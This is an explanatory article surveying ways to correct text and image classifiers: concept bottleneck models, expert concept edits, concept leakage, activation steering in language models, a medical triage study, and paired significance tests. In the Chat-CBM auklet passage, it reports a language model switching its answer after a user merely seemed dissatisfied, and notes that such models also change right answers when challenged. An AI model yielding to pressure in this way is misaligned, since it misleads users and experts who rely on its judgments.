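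The expert should not adjust the other three concepts, even to confirm them. Suppose the 95th percentile is 0.98 for each of them. Correctly marking food, service and ambiance as positive would raise their activations to 0.98 and the total to 4.03, and the review would be back at five stars. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out that replacing an activation with a percentile can make a prediction worse even when the old and new values agree about the concept.

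Using percentiles also requires enough training reviews with each value. CEBaB's own concepts have enough. For noise, about 13 percent of its texts express a negative opinion and 9 percent a positive one, so the 5th and 95th percentiles should fall among clear cases. But Tan and colleagues added six concepts that ChatGPT had proposed. For four of these, including location and menu variety, fewer than 4 percent of reviews are negative, so the 5th percentile probably belongs to a review that expresses no opinion. An expert who marked the location as bad would in effect be setting it to unknown.

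Tan and colleagues tested corrections on this larger set of ten concepts, and accuracy rose substantially as they corrected more of them. When they instead set concepts to random values, to imitate an expert's mistakes, accuracy fell, but only slightly if no more than two were wrong. These results measure overall accuracy, not how many correct ratings the corrections made wrong. The values used as corrections also weren't always correct, because ChatGPT had labeled the six added concepts.

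One example is a review of a bakery in Las Vegas. The customer likes nearly everything but warns of a huge line at lunchtime. The correct rating is 4, but the model predicted 5, having detected no opinion about the waiting time. ChatGPT's concept labels correctly made the waiting time negative but wrongly made the waiting area positive. With both changes, the model predicted 4. A person then set the waiting area back to unknown and the rating stayed at 4, so someone checking only the rating would have missed the mistaken label.

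### Which concept to correct first

An expert can check every concept if a model has only four, but if it has 112 or 476, we need a way to choose which ones to show. We could show the concepts with the largest weights or those the model predicts with the least confidence. A third option combines weight and uncertainty to estimate how much correcting a concept would change the prediction.

*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) describes two existing methods of the third kind. For each concept, both methods calculate how much the probability of the predicted label would change if the concept were present and if it were absent, then average the two changes, weighted by the model's probabilities that the concept is present or absent. The expert first checks the concept with the largest average change. One limitation is that a large change may be towards the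 wrong label.

A simpler version works for the Phoenix review. Suppose each concept is either positive, with a true value of 1, or not, with a true value of 0, and the activation $a$ is the probability that it is positive. The expected change in the score is then $2wa(1-a)$, where $w$ is the weight. The last row shows the change that the expert would actually make by entering the true values, with 1 for positive and 0.5 for unknown:

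| | Food | Service | Ambiance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Activation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected change | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Change with true values | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

Noise is the concept the model got wrong, but none of the three rankings puts it first. Ranking by weight puts food first. Ranking by uncertainty puts service first and leaves noise tied with food and ambiance, because the model is equally confident about all three. Ranking by expected change also puts service first, with noise third. Misplaced confidence also kept the Phoenix review out of the low-confidence batch.

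Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, use a formula like the one behind the last row. Their gain for concept $k$ is

$$\text{Gain}_k = |w_k| \cdot |c_k^* - \hat{c}_k|$$

where $\hat{c}_k$ is the predicted value and $c_k^*$ the true one. They took misclassified images of birds, skin lesions and everyday objects, and corrected one concept at a time until the label came out right. Ordering the concepts by gain took fewer corrections than ordering them by weight on all three datasets.

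The method needs the correct label to choose $c_k^*$. It treats a concept as present if its weight for that label is positive and absent otherwise, regardless of what the image shows. This finds the smallest set of changes that would flip a prediction, which is useful for understanding an error, but as a correction it has the same effect as overriding the label.

Shen and colleagues ran a more realistic test on news articles from AG News and restaurant reviews from CEBaB. GPT-4 proposed and scored the concepts. Three doctoral students then labelled the concepts in a small set of misclassified texts, so that the corrections reflected the content of the texts. Ranking concepts for correction by weight times predicted value did worse than choosing them at random, probably because this ranking favours concepts that the model predicts are present with high confidence, and those predictions are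 often right.

Their own method did better than both. It trains a set of small decision trees to imitate the label layer, using a yes-or-no version of each concept and at most three concepts per tree. For a given text, the program finds the path the text takes through each tree, ranks the paths by how strongly they influence the prediction, and gives the expert the concepts on the top path to check. This corrected the label in fewer rounds and left fewer texts that no correction could fix. The other methods also failed on every text that this one failed on.

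In one review, a customer praises the food, the service and the friendly staff, and wishes only that the music had been a little quieter. The correct rating was 4 stars, but the model predicted 5. The trees selected "customer expectations" for correction, a concept the model had relied on heavily although the customer never mentions expectations. An expert might well have started with the noise instead. Correcting "customer expectations" fixed the rating in one round, and no other ranking led to the correct rating.

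### Getting a machine to label the concepts

Someone has to label every concept in every training text, which is more work than labelling the texts themselves. Tan and colleagues gave part of this job to ChatGPT (the GPT-4 version). They showed it three labelled examples and asked whether each new review was positive, negative or unknown on a given concept. On the CEBaB texts, which already had human labels, they could check its answers. The last column shows how accurate a program would be if it always gave the concept's most common value:

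| Concept | ChatGPT | Always the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 77.9% | 40.8% |
| Service | 78.7% | 48.2% |
| Ambiance | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| Noise | 77.7% | 78.7% |

The labels are clearly useful for food and service, but for noise, a program that always answered "unknown" would have done slightly better than ChatGPT. Accuracy on film reviews ranged from 60.5 percent for emotional impact to 73 percent for acting. Language models have improved a lot since 2023, but these figures are a good reason to check each concept separately before training on machine labels.

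Adding the machine-labelled reviews to the training data unchanged made BERT's concept predictions worse. Tan and colleagues fixed this with C³M, a method that blends pairs of training examples by averaging their vectors, concept labels and ratings, so that a wrong machine label rarely counts in full. Compared with training on the same data unblended, C³M raised concept accuracy from 89.6 to 94.4 percent and rating accuracy from 68.2 to 70.6 percent.

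Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, needed a cheaper method because their datasets were much larger. Asking a language model about 476 concepts in each of 560,000 texts would take 267 million queries. They replaced the queries with a comparison of vectors:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts that are typical of each label, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
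2. A small model converts every concept and every text into a vector, and the dot product of the two vectors is the concept's score for that text.
3. A program sets a score to zero if it is negative, or if the concept belongs to a different label from the text's own.
4. The encoder and concept layer learn to reproduce these scores.
5. A linear label layer learns to predict the label from the activations, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

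Scoring their largest datasets took about 1.6 hours each. A language model with 8 billion weights took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts. These are the accuracies in percent with RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT:

| | Film reviews (SST2) | Yelp reviews | AG News | DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| Concepts, without step 3 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
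| Concepts, with step 3 | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |

Step 3 closes almost the whole gap, but it does so by using the correct label. Suppose a customer praises the lobster, complains about the bill and leaves a negative review. The concept "Amazing flavors" belongs to the positive label, so the program sets its score to zero, even though the customer said the food was good. The concept layer is then partly learning to predict the label instead of the concepts themselves. People who looked at the texts with the highest activations still rated how well they matched the concepts at 4.1 out of 5 on average. But these are the easiest cases, and an expert will mostly be correcting reviews with mixed opinions.

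### What the concepts leave out

Correct concept values can still give the wrong rating. The Phoenix reviewer was positive about the service, food and ambiance, expressed no opinion about the noise, and gave 4 stars. Another diner with the same four opinions might give 5, perhaps because the meal was cheap. The model has no concept for price, so it gives both reviews the same rating once their concepts are correct. If the noise activation was too high for both, the model's 5-star prediction for the second review was right by luck, and correcting the activation would make it wrong.

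Estimates of how much accuracy the bottleneck costs vary a lot. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with CEBaB's human labels, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 68.8 to 67.3 percent and RoBERTa's from 71.4 to 71.0. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, found a far higher cost. They predicted the overall sentiment of CEBaB reviews, which is easier than predicting stars, and the opinions in reviews of medicines:

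| Model | CEBaB | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 88.8% | 63.7% |
| Concept bottleneck, linear label layer | 71.4% | 34.6% |
| Concept bottleneck, boosted decision trees as label layer | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| Concept embeddings | 89.6% | 66.8% |

One important difference between the two studies is that Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder together with the concepts, while De Santis and colleagues used vectors from Mixtral, a language model they did not fine-tune. The linear version's accuracy on CEBaB varied by nearly 10 points between runs, so its training was unstable. Decision trees did much better as the label layer, which suggests that missing concepts were not the main problem there.

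Concept embeddings, in the last row, give the model more room. Instead of a single number, each concept gets two vectors computed from the text, $c_j^+$ for when the concept is present and $c_j^-$ for when it is absent. The model mixes them according to the probability $p_j$ that the concept is present:

$$c_j = p_j\,c_j^+ + (1-p_j)\,c_j^-$$

The label layer receives the mixed vectors. To correct a concept, the expert sets $p_j$ to 1 or 0, but neither value suits the Phoenix error well. Setting $p_j$ to 0.5 produces an even blend of a positive and a negative opinion, which the label layer may treat differently from no opinion. A developer could avoid this by using two concepts, one for whether the reviewer expresses an opinion about the noise and one for whether that opinion is positive or negative.

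The extra room can also make corrections less effective. Both vectors come from the whole review, so they can still carry information about the rating after the expert has changed $p_j$. De Santis and colleagues therefore corrected concepts at random during training, each with a probability of 0.5, so that the label layer learned to use corrected values. In tests, corrections then raised accuracy by several points. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues penalise a wrong label more heavily during training if the model has already received several corrections, and they also train the model to choose which concept the expert should check next. In experiments on images, corrections improved their models much more than they improved earlier ones.

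Experts can also add concepts that the model is missing. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier whose label layer is a language model, which takes a written list of concepts and picks from a shortlist of labels. In one example, it mistook a crested auklet, a small seabird, for a rhinoceros auklet. It corrected its answer after the user told it that the bird had a forward-arching feather on its head, which was not among the model's 112 concepts. The language model also raised accuracy on the bird photos from 75.2 to 81.5 percent, close to the 82.5 percent of an ordinary network.

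But a label layer that accepts corrections can also change its answer in response to a message that adds no facts about the input. In another version of the auklet example, the user only told the model to compare the whole set of concepts rather than rely on one or two, and the model switched to the right species. It may have reasoned better the second time, or it may have moved to the next name on the shortlist because the user seemed dissatisfied. Language models that change their answers when challenged also change right answers, so this kind of correction needs testing on cases the model already gets right.

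### When an activation means more than its name

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's activation carries information about the label beyond what the concept's name covers. Joint training encourages this. For example, if enthusiastic reviewers tend to give five stars, training can lower the loss by making the noise activation rise slightly with general enthusiasm, as long as the noise predictions don't get much worse. Zhang and colleagues describe sequential training as a compromise because the concept part never learns from the final label. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but usually gives less accurate labels.

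When a concept's activation leaks other information, correcting the concept can remove that information too. Suppose the Phoenix review's noise activation is 0.9 partly because of the hip hop and partly because the reviewer is so enthusiastic. Setting it to 0.5 removes both effects. The rating falls to four stars, which is correct for this review, but the same correction on an equally enthusiastic five-star review would remove some of the evidence for its rating. A leaking model can therefore become less accurate when an expert gives it true concept values, and this may have happened to Koh and colleagues' X-ray model with the low concept weight.

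High accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. Shi and colleagues repeat an argument from earlier work on image models that applies to any classifier with a linear label layer. An ordinary classifier computes its scores as $Wz$. A bottleneck computes $W_F W_C z$, where $W_C$ turns $z$ into concepts and $W_F$ turns concepts into scores. With enough concepts, $W_C$ can be filled with random numbers and there will still be a $W_F$ that makes the two results almost equal. The labels would be as good as before even though the concepts meant nothing. With BERT's 768-number vectors, four concepts are far too few for this, but several hundred may come close.

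CEBaB allows a direct check for leakage because its crowdworkers rewrote reviews to change one aspect at a time. If a rewrite changes only the food from good to bad, the noise activation should stay the same. If it drops, the activation was tracking something besides noise.

Rounding each activation to a plain yes or no is a cruder test, which removes any extra information carried in the decimals. In He and colleagues' comparison, such a model identified 70.8 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 75.2 percent for the standard bottleneck. Leakage may account for some of that difference, but rounding also removes real uncertainty about whether a concept is present.

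### Making a correction last

Correcting the noise value fixes the prediction for the Phoenix review but does not change the model. The expert can make the correction last by storing it for reuse, editing the label layer or retraining the concept layer.

A stored correction works much like the stored feedback for prompts. The program saves the review's vector with the instruction "noise: unknown" and applies the instruction when a new review has a similar vector and the model again predicts a positive opinion of the noise. Storing the concept is better than storing the rating, because the next review that mentions a playlist may describe terrible service. A rating copied from the Phoenix review would then be badly wrong, but "noise: unknown" would still be right, and the label layer would compute the rating from the other concepts. Retrieval can still pick the wrong reviews, as with prompts.

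Editing the label layer takes seconds and affects every later review. In the invented example, lowering the weight for noise from 1.2 to 1.0 reduces the Phoenix review's score from 4.13 to 3.95, which is four stars. But if another diner did praise the quiet and their review has the same four activations, its predicted rating also drops from five stars to four. The error was in the activation, and the new weight applies whether the activation is right or wrong.

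Sun and colleagues made a more drastic edit of this kind by removing the concept "overpriced" from their Yelp model, reasoning that standards for prices differ between people and places. The edit mostly affected the reviews it was meant to. It changed 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive, and a separate language model classified 79 percent of those reviews as complaining about prices.

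Removing the concept may have turned many correct predictions into errors. Sun and colleagues' best Yelp model was 98.1 percent accurate, so it made about 740 errors on the 38,000 test reviews. If that is the model they edited, at least 1,900 of the changed predictions had matched the original labels. The customers who complained about the bill had left negative reviews. Removing a concept in this way changes the label's meaning from "did the customer like it?" to something like "was the food good?". A site may want that change, but it should choose it deliberately and relabel its test set to match.

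For the Phoenix error, retraining part of the concept layer is probably the best of the three, if the expert can find more reviews like it. The developer collects reviews that merely mention music, labelled "noise: unknown", and others that praise it, labelled "noise: positive", then trains only $u_{\text{noise}}$ and $b_{\text{noise}}$, which are fewer than 800 numbers with BERT. The activations for food, service and ambiance stay the same for every text, so a rating can change only if the noise activation does, which ordinary fine-tuning on the ratings doesn't guarantee.

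None of the papers above tried this on flagged errors. Like retraining only the last layer, it fails if z doesn't distinguish a mention of music from praise. If the developer then trains the encoder as well, the other three activations can change, so they need replay to keep those activations stable.

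## Steering concepts inside general-purpose language models

Correcting the noise value worked for the Phoenix review because the label layer received only the four concept values. A general-purpose language model has no such layer. It writes its label as text, one token at a time, and each token can depend on anything in the model's internal state. Even if an expert finds and changes the part of that state that represents the reviewer's opinion of the noise, the hip hop can still affect the rating through other parts.

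*Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes the company's 8-billion-weight language model of the same name, which scores each possible token by adding three contributions. One comes from about 33,000 named concepts, one from about 100,000 concepts the model learned on its own during training, and one from a residual that holds the rest. An expert can change a named concept, but the other two contributions may carry the same information.

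### Adding a vector to the model's state

Activation steering also works on models without named concepts. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector $h$ for every token, called the hidden state. Steering changes it to

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a direction that should represent the concept and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. The weights stay the same. To find $v$ for noise, a developer could run the model on reviews that praise the noise level and on reviews that don't mention it, average the hidden states of each group, and subtract the second average from the first. For the Phoenix review, $\alpha$ would be negative.

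Much of the work on correcting errors this way builds on Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, who wanted models to give more truthful answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, on each attention head (a component that carries information between tokens). The probe learns to tell true answers from false ones.
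2. Keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each, compute the direction from the average false answer to the average true one.
3. Add that direction to the head's output for every token the model writes. The size of the push is $\alpha$ times the standard deviation of the head's values along that direction.

The main score combines truthfulness with informativeness, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by always answering "I have no comment". Steering raised it from 32.5 to 65.1 percent for Alpaca, an early chat model. These are the results for LLaMA-7B, an older model from Meta, when each method could use only 5 percent of the questions:

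| | Truthful and informative | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| Steering | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Worked examples and steering | 51.4% | 32.5% |

Worked examples did better than steering, and adding steering to them gained only 2 points. Steering made almost no difference to the multiple-choice results, which are closer to classification, but directions learned from TruthfulQA did raise MMLU accuracy from 35.7 to 40.2 percent. The choice of direction also mattered. In a separate comparison, using the difference between averages raised the main score by almost 12 points, while a random direction raised it by less than one.

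Another way to find directions is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a set of many thousands. People can then try to name these directions, called features, and strengthen or weaken them.

### The triage study

Basu and colleagues tested these ideas on a high-stakes classification task. A physician wrote half of the 400 cases, and the rest came from real messages sent by patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 cases contained a hazard. Steerling-8B detected 51 of these, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, detected 65.

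The researchers then tried four methods. In Steerling, they changed the values of 20 concepts associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they raised 20 sparse autoencoder features to the level typical of caught hazards. The other two methods also used Qwen and were almost identical. Both added a vector pointing from the average missed hazard to the average caught one, at layer 22 in one case and layer 23 in the other. The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written hazards:

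| | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Steerling-8B** | | |
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high value from caught cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | | |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
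| Vector at layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Concept steering was no better than changing random concepts. The autoencoder features had no effect. The vector at layer 23 did best, with a net gain of 15 hazards, but it left 60 of the 79 errors uncorrected.

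Basu and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen's hidden states. The best probe separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while Qwen's written answers caught only 45 percent of the hazards. They describe the difference as a 53-point gap between the information in the model's hidden states and its written answers, and conclude that current methods cannot reliably close it.

### How large the gap is

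The 53-point gap comes from subtracting a sensitivity, the share of hazards caught, from an AUROC. Only sensitivity depends on the cut-off for calling a case urgent, so a model could rank every case perfectly and still catch only 45 percent of hazards if its cut-off were too strict. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The best probe was right on 96 percent of the cases and Qwen's answers on 70 percent, a gap of 26 points.

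Even that may overstate how much information about hazards Qwen encodes. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that detected only whether a case was invented or real would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe on Qwen's first layer already scored 0.96, before the model had done much processing, so differences in vocabulary and style could explain much of the result.

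The written answers were also better than the first keyword search indicated. That search matched "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider", a natural way to answer a prompt that identifies the user as a care coordinator. A refined search raised Qwen's measured sensitivity from 0.451 to 0.729, or from 65 hazards to 105, so Qwen had probably recommended the right kind of action for about half of the 79 hazards first counted as missed. Changing the search added 40 hazards, compared with 15 from the best steering, though a broader search can also add false alarms.

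Basu and colleagues argue that the search doesn't bias the comparison because it affects steered and unsteered answers equally. But they computed the steering vector from hazards that the first search had sorted into caught and missed. The vector may therefore partly reflect differences in how advice is worded, and some of the 19 corrections may be answers that changed from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor".

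The best result has other limitations. The researchers used the same 144 hazards to compute the vector, choose the best of five strengths, and test it. They also ran out of computing time before finishing the random-direction control at that strength. At half that strength, the vector had a net gain of 10 and a random direction had a net loss of 6, so the direction probably matters.

The table also leaves out the harmless cases. Qwen had correctly cleared 216 of them, but Basu and colleagues don't report how many of those became false alarms after steering. Fifteen new false alarms, or 7 percent, would cancel the net gain.

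### Why editing Steerling's concepts failed

The concept results are even weaker evidence on whether a model's knowledge can be turned into right answers, because Steerling showed little sign of knowing how to do the task. It flagged 35 percent of the hazards and 30 percent of the harmless cases. The probes that found hidden knowledge were all on Qwen. The triage prompt consisted of instructions, but Steerling-8B is a base model, meaning that it has learned to continue text and has had no further training in following instructions (Nguyen, 2026, *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, a Guide Labs post).

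The concept activations in Steerling don't seem to have been wrong, either. In the Phoenix review, the noise activation was too high, so there was something to correct, whereas Steerling's chosen hazard concepts had an average activation of 0.053 in the cases it caught and 0.051 in those it missed. Basu and colleagues also reported that setting these concepts to zero worked best, which makes no sense if the model relies on them to recognise a hazard.

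The edit was small but reversed more than half of the correct detections, most likely because any edit made the model write a new answer that had little to do with the old one. After the researchers set random concepts to zero, Steerling caught 31 percent of the hazards it had previously missed and 38 percent of those it had previously caught. The two figures would be equal if the second answer were completely independent of the first. The baseline answers involved some random choice of words, and apparently the steered ones did too. The study did not run the unedited model a second time with a different random seed, which would have shown how many answers change without an edit.

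Guide Labs drew Steerling's 33,732 concepts from web pages, computer code, mathematics and scientific writing, as Monson, Azim and Adebayo (2025) explain in *Atlas*. Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, but the list is broader than that. Most of the concepts are topics, such as "orbital mechanics", and Guide Labs also used topics to test steering. Nguyen added each of 100 concepts to 20 prompts, and a language model scored how strongly the concept appeared in the text. The average score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the text kept 84 percent of its original quality score. Steering can therefore change what Steerling writes about, but making it write about allergic reactions doesn't necessarily make it tell anyone to call an ambulance.

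Guide Labs also reports that concepts supply over 84 percent of the contributions to Steerling's token scores. That figure includes the 100,000 discovered concepts, while Basu and colleagues edited 20 of the named ones, so it doesn't necessarily contradict their view that concepts contribute next to nothing.

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the autoencoder edit, but a fault in the code is a simpler possible explanation. Replacing a hidden state with an imperfect copy usually changes at least a few answers, and here nothing changed even when they doubled the strength of the edit or used random features. They also trained the autoencoder on little data, 62,662 token vectors from the same 400 cases, which is fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. It was not very sparse either, using an average of 1,455 features per token.

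The researchers also tried a simpler alternative, adding a sentence to Steerling's prompt that asked it to watch for signs of urgency, including drug interactions, allergic reactions and suicidal thoughts. They chart the correction rate with this prompt but don't give the number, and they don't report the disruption rate. They didn't try the sentence on Qwen, the model trained to follow instructions.

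### What a fixed vector can correct

A simplified model shows what steering can and can't do. Suppose the triage label depends on a score $w \cdot h$, and the model calls a message urgent when the score is above some threshold. After steering, the score is

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\, w \cdot v$$

The last term is the same for every message, so steering has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The model will catch more hazards and raise more false alarms, but it will still rank the messages in the same order. In a real model, later layers make the shift vary between texts, so this is only an approximation. It suggests that steering should help when most errors go in the same direction, as when a model is too reluctant to call messages urgent.

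Steering is good at changing how readily a model does something. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, which could answer each question or decline. The share of questions declined ranged from 66.5 percent with steering towards low confidence to 7 percent with steering towards high confidence. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), steering raised the number of declined questions from 132 to 316 out of 400, and only 13 questions went from declined to answered. The same study warns that a steering vector can change a model's answers even if the model doesn't normally use it to reach them.

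Steering did not have the same success when the right answer differed from case to case. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied multiple-choice medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after reasoning through them. A probe identified these failures with 71.6 percent accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7 percent from always guessing the more common type. Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, and none made a noticeable difference. The same code did change how often the model refused requests, so it was working.

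Liu's explanation is that the direction for these failures overlaps by about 88 percent with a general direction separating right from wrong answers, which the model also needs to reason correctly. Pushing along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The direction for refusal had almost no such overlap. Another, more basic problem may be that a fixed vector can't point to the right option when it is A for one question and C for the next. Taking a majority vote over ten answers, without steering, raised accuracy by 7.4 points on held-out questions.

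An expert's correction is often quite specific, which is another difficulty. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared steering with prompting on increasingly precise targets. These are scores from 0 to 4 for how well Qwen 2.5 7B, the model in the triage study, met targets about sentiment:

| Target | Example | Difference between averages | Instruction in the prompt |
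|---|---|---|---|
| General aim | Show enthusiasm | 2.44 | 2.67 |
| Way of expressing it | Use celebratory emphasis | 2.25 | 2.73 |
| Exact wording | Include "hooray" | 0.01 | 2.36 |

A vector trained specifically for steering scored 1.25 on exact wording, still well below the instruction. These tests did not involve classification, but a rule such as "mentioning music is not by itself an opinion about noise" is closer to the lower rows of the table than to the first. An expert can write that rule in a sentence, whereas finding a vector for it would require the same two kinds of review as fine-tuning.

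### Choosing the strength and the cases

The right strength also varies by concept. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers with three small models and 150 concepts. The concept didn't appear if the push was too weak, and the answer stopped making sense if it was too strong. Averaged over all strengths tested, steering succeeded only 11 to 23 percent of the time, depending on the model and method. Some concepts worked over a wide range of strengths and others over a very narrow one, so a developer has to tune $\alpha$ for each concept on development cases. Fan and colleagues could partly predict the outcome from the first few tokens, with a macro F1 of about 0.7 on new concepts, which reduces the computation needed for the search.

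Larger models may also resist steering. *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026) describes how Llama 3.3 70B, when steering pushes it off topic, sometimes restarts its answer and returns to the task while the steering is still on.

The other way to reduce the damage is to steer only some of the cases. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, optimise the direction and then calibrate when and how strongly to apply it. The method leaves the answer unchanged when it can't find a high-confidence correction. They report that this reduced errors across several datasets and model families, which is better evidence that steering can correct mistakes than anything in the triage study. In the threshold example, the shift then varies between messages, so steering can change their order.

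*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a simple version of this idea, using a probe to decide on which questions to steer the models towards answering "unknown". Among questions that the models had answered wrongly and with little certainty, the share they declined to answer rose by 29 percentage points for LLaMA, 25 for Qwen and 17 for Gemma. Steering on every question, at a strength with the same side effects, raised the share by 25, 12 and 15 points. Declining to answer is useful if a person can take over the case, but it doesn't supply the right label.

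A probe accurate enough to decide when to steer may make steering unnecessary. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate monitor that sends likely errors to a person. If the list of labels is fixed, the probe can also supply the label. A probe that predicts the opinion of the noise from a hidden state does the same job as the concept layer of a small bottleneck model, and its output can go directly to a label layer without the language model writing anything.

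## Testing a correction and comparing the methods on the same data

Steering, fine-tuning and changing the prompt can all make a classifier get cases wrong that it previously got right. To decide whether to keep a correction, the developer runs the old and new versions of the classifier on the same held-out cases and counts the errors fixed and the errors introduced.

### Telling a real gain from luck

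Suppose the restaurant site tries a correction on 1,000 held-out reviews, 800 of which the old version rated correctly:

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 778 | 22 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 160 |

The correction rate is 20 percent and the disruption rate is 2.75 percent. Accuracy rises from 80.0 to 81.8 percent, but the gain might differ on another 1,000 reviews.

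McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 62 reviews that changed between right and wrong. If the correction generally did as much harm as good, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test measures how unusual a split of 40 to 22 would then be. With $b$ for the number of errors corrected and $c$ for the number of right answers broken, the statistic is

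$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(18-1)^2}{62} = 4.66$$

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 3 percent of the time (p = 0.03), which is below the usual 5 percent threshold. The gain is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 3.3 points.

Subtracting 1 in the formula makes the test stricter, arguably too strict. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios where there was no real difference to find. A test with a 5 percent limit should give a false alarm in at most 5 percent of such cases. The version above averaged 1.9 percent, which means that it also misses many real improvements, and they advise against it. They recommend the mid-p version, which averaged 3.5 percent and never went above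 5. It works directly with coin-toss probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mid}} = 2\,P(X \le 22) - P(X = 22)$$

Here $X$ is the number of heads in 62 tosses. The result is 0.023, so the choice of version does not change the conclusion in this example.

If the developer ignored the pairing and treated 80.0 and 81.8 percent as results from two separate samples of 1,000 reviews, p would be about 0.3, and the correction would look like it might have done nothing. The developer should save both versions' answers to every review, because the two accuracy figures alone aren't enough to run the paired test.

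A correction that changes many answers also needs a larger net gain to be convincing. If it fixed the classifier's answers on 140 reviews and introduced errors on 122 others, accuracy would still rise by 1.8 points, but the statistic would drop to 1.10 and p would rise to 0.29.

The random audit described earlier contains 1,000 reviews and only 50 errors. A correction that repairs half of these errors can break at most 12 of the 950 right answers, or 1.3 percent, and still show a significant gain on the test. Most of the corrections in the earlier sections would not meet that standard on a classifier that is already 95 percent accurate.

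A few changed answers can be statistically significant if they all go in the same direction. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with a program that applies explicit rules at deciding whether a contract clause is a promise not to sue. The program was right on 150 of 154 clauses and GPT-5.4 on 143. The program avoided seven of GPT-5.4's errors and made no new ones, which gives p = 0.016 with the exact version of the test. If it had avoided only five and made no new ones, the same test would give p = 0.06.

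A correction can improve accuracy significantly and still introduce many new errors. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues edited concepts in a classifier of bird photos, and accuracy rose from 76.46 to 83.16 percent. The edits corrected 60.67 percent of the errors (roughly 830 photos) but made 9.92 percent of the right answers wrong (roughly 440 photos). That gain would be highly significant under McNemar's test. If the labels were patients' diagnoses, though, someone would have to review the 440 new errors before accepting the correction.

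McNemar's test applies to accuracy. For macro F1, the developer can resample the test set instead, drawing 1,000 reviews at random with repeats allowed and computing both versions' scores on them. Doing this several thousand times shows how much the difference between the scores varies. When several texts share a source, the developer should draw them as a group, which in CEBaB means keeping rewritten versions of the same review together.

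None of these calculations helps if the developer designed the correction on the same cases, or tried twenty corrections and reported the best one.

### The comparison in the CLEAR paper

Tan and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning, activation steering and concept correction on the same texts, which few studies have done. They used three datasets:

- CEBaB, with 1,685 test reviews of restaurants
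- IMDB-C, with 50 test reviews of films, labelled positive or negative, and concepts such as acting and storyline
- ASAP-C, with 283 test essays by students, graded from 0 to 9, and concepts such as reasoning and language

Two master's students who had tutored English writing labelled the concepts in ASAP-C, and a third person settled their disagreements. Tan and colleagues divided the original grades, which ran from 0 to 100, into ten groups of equal size. This makes the task easier than real grading, where most essays fall near the middle.

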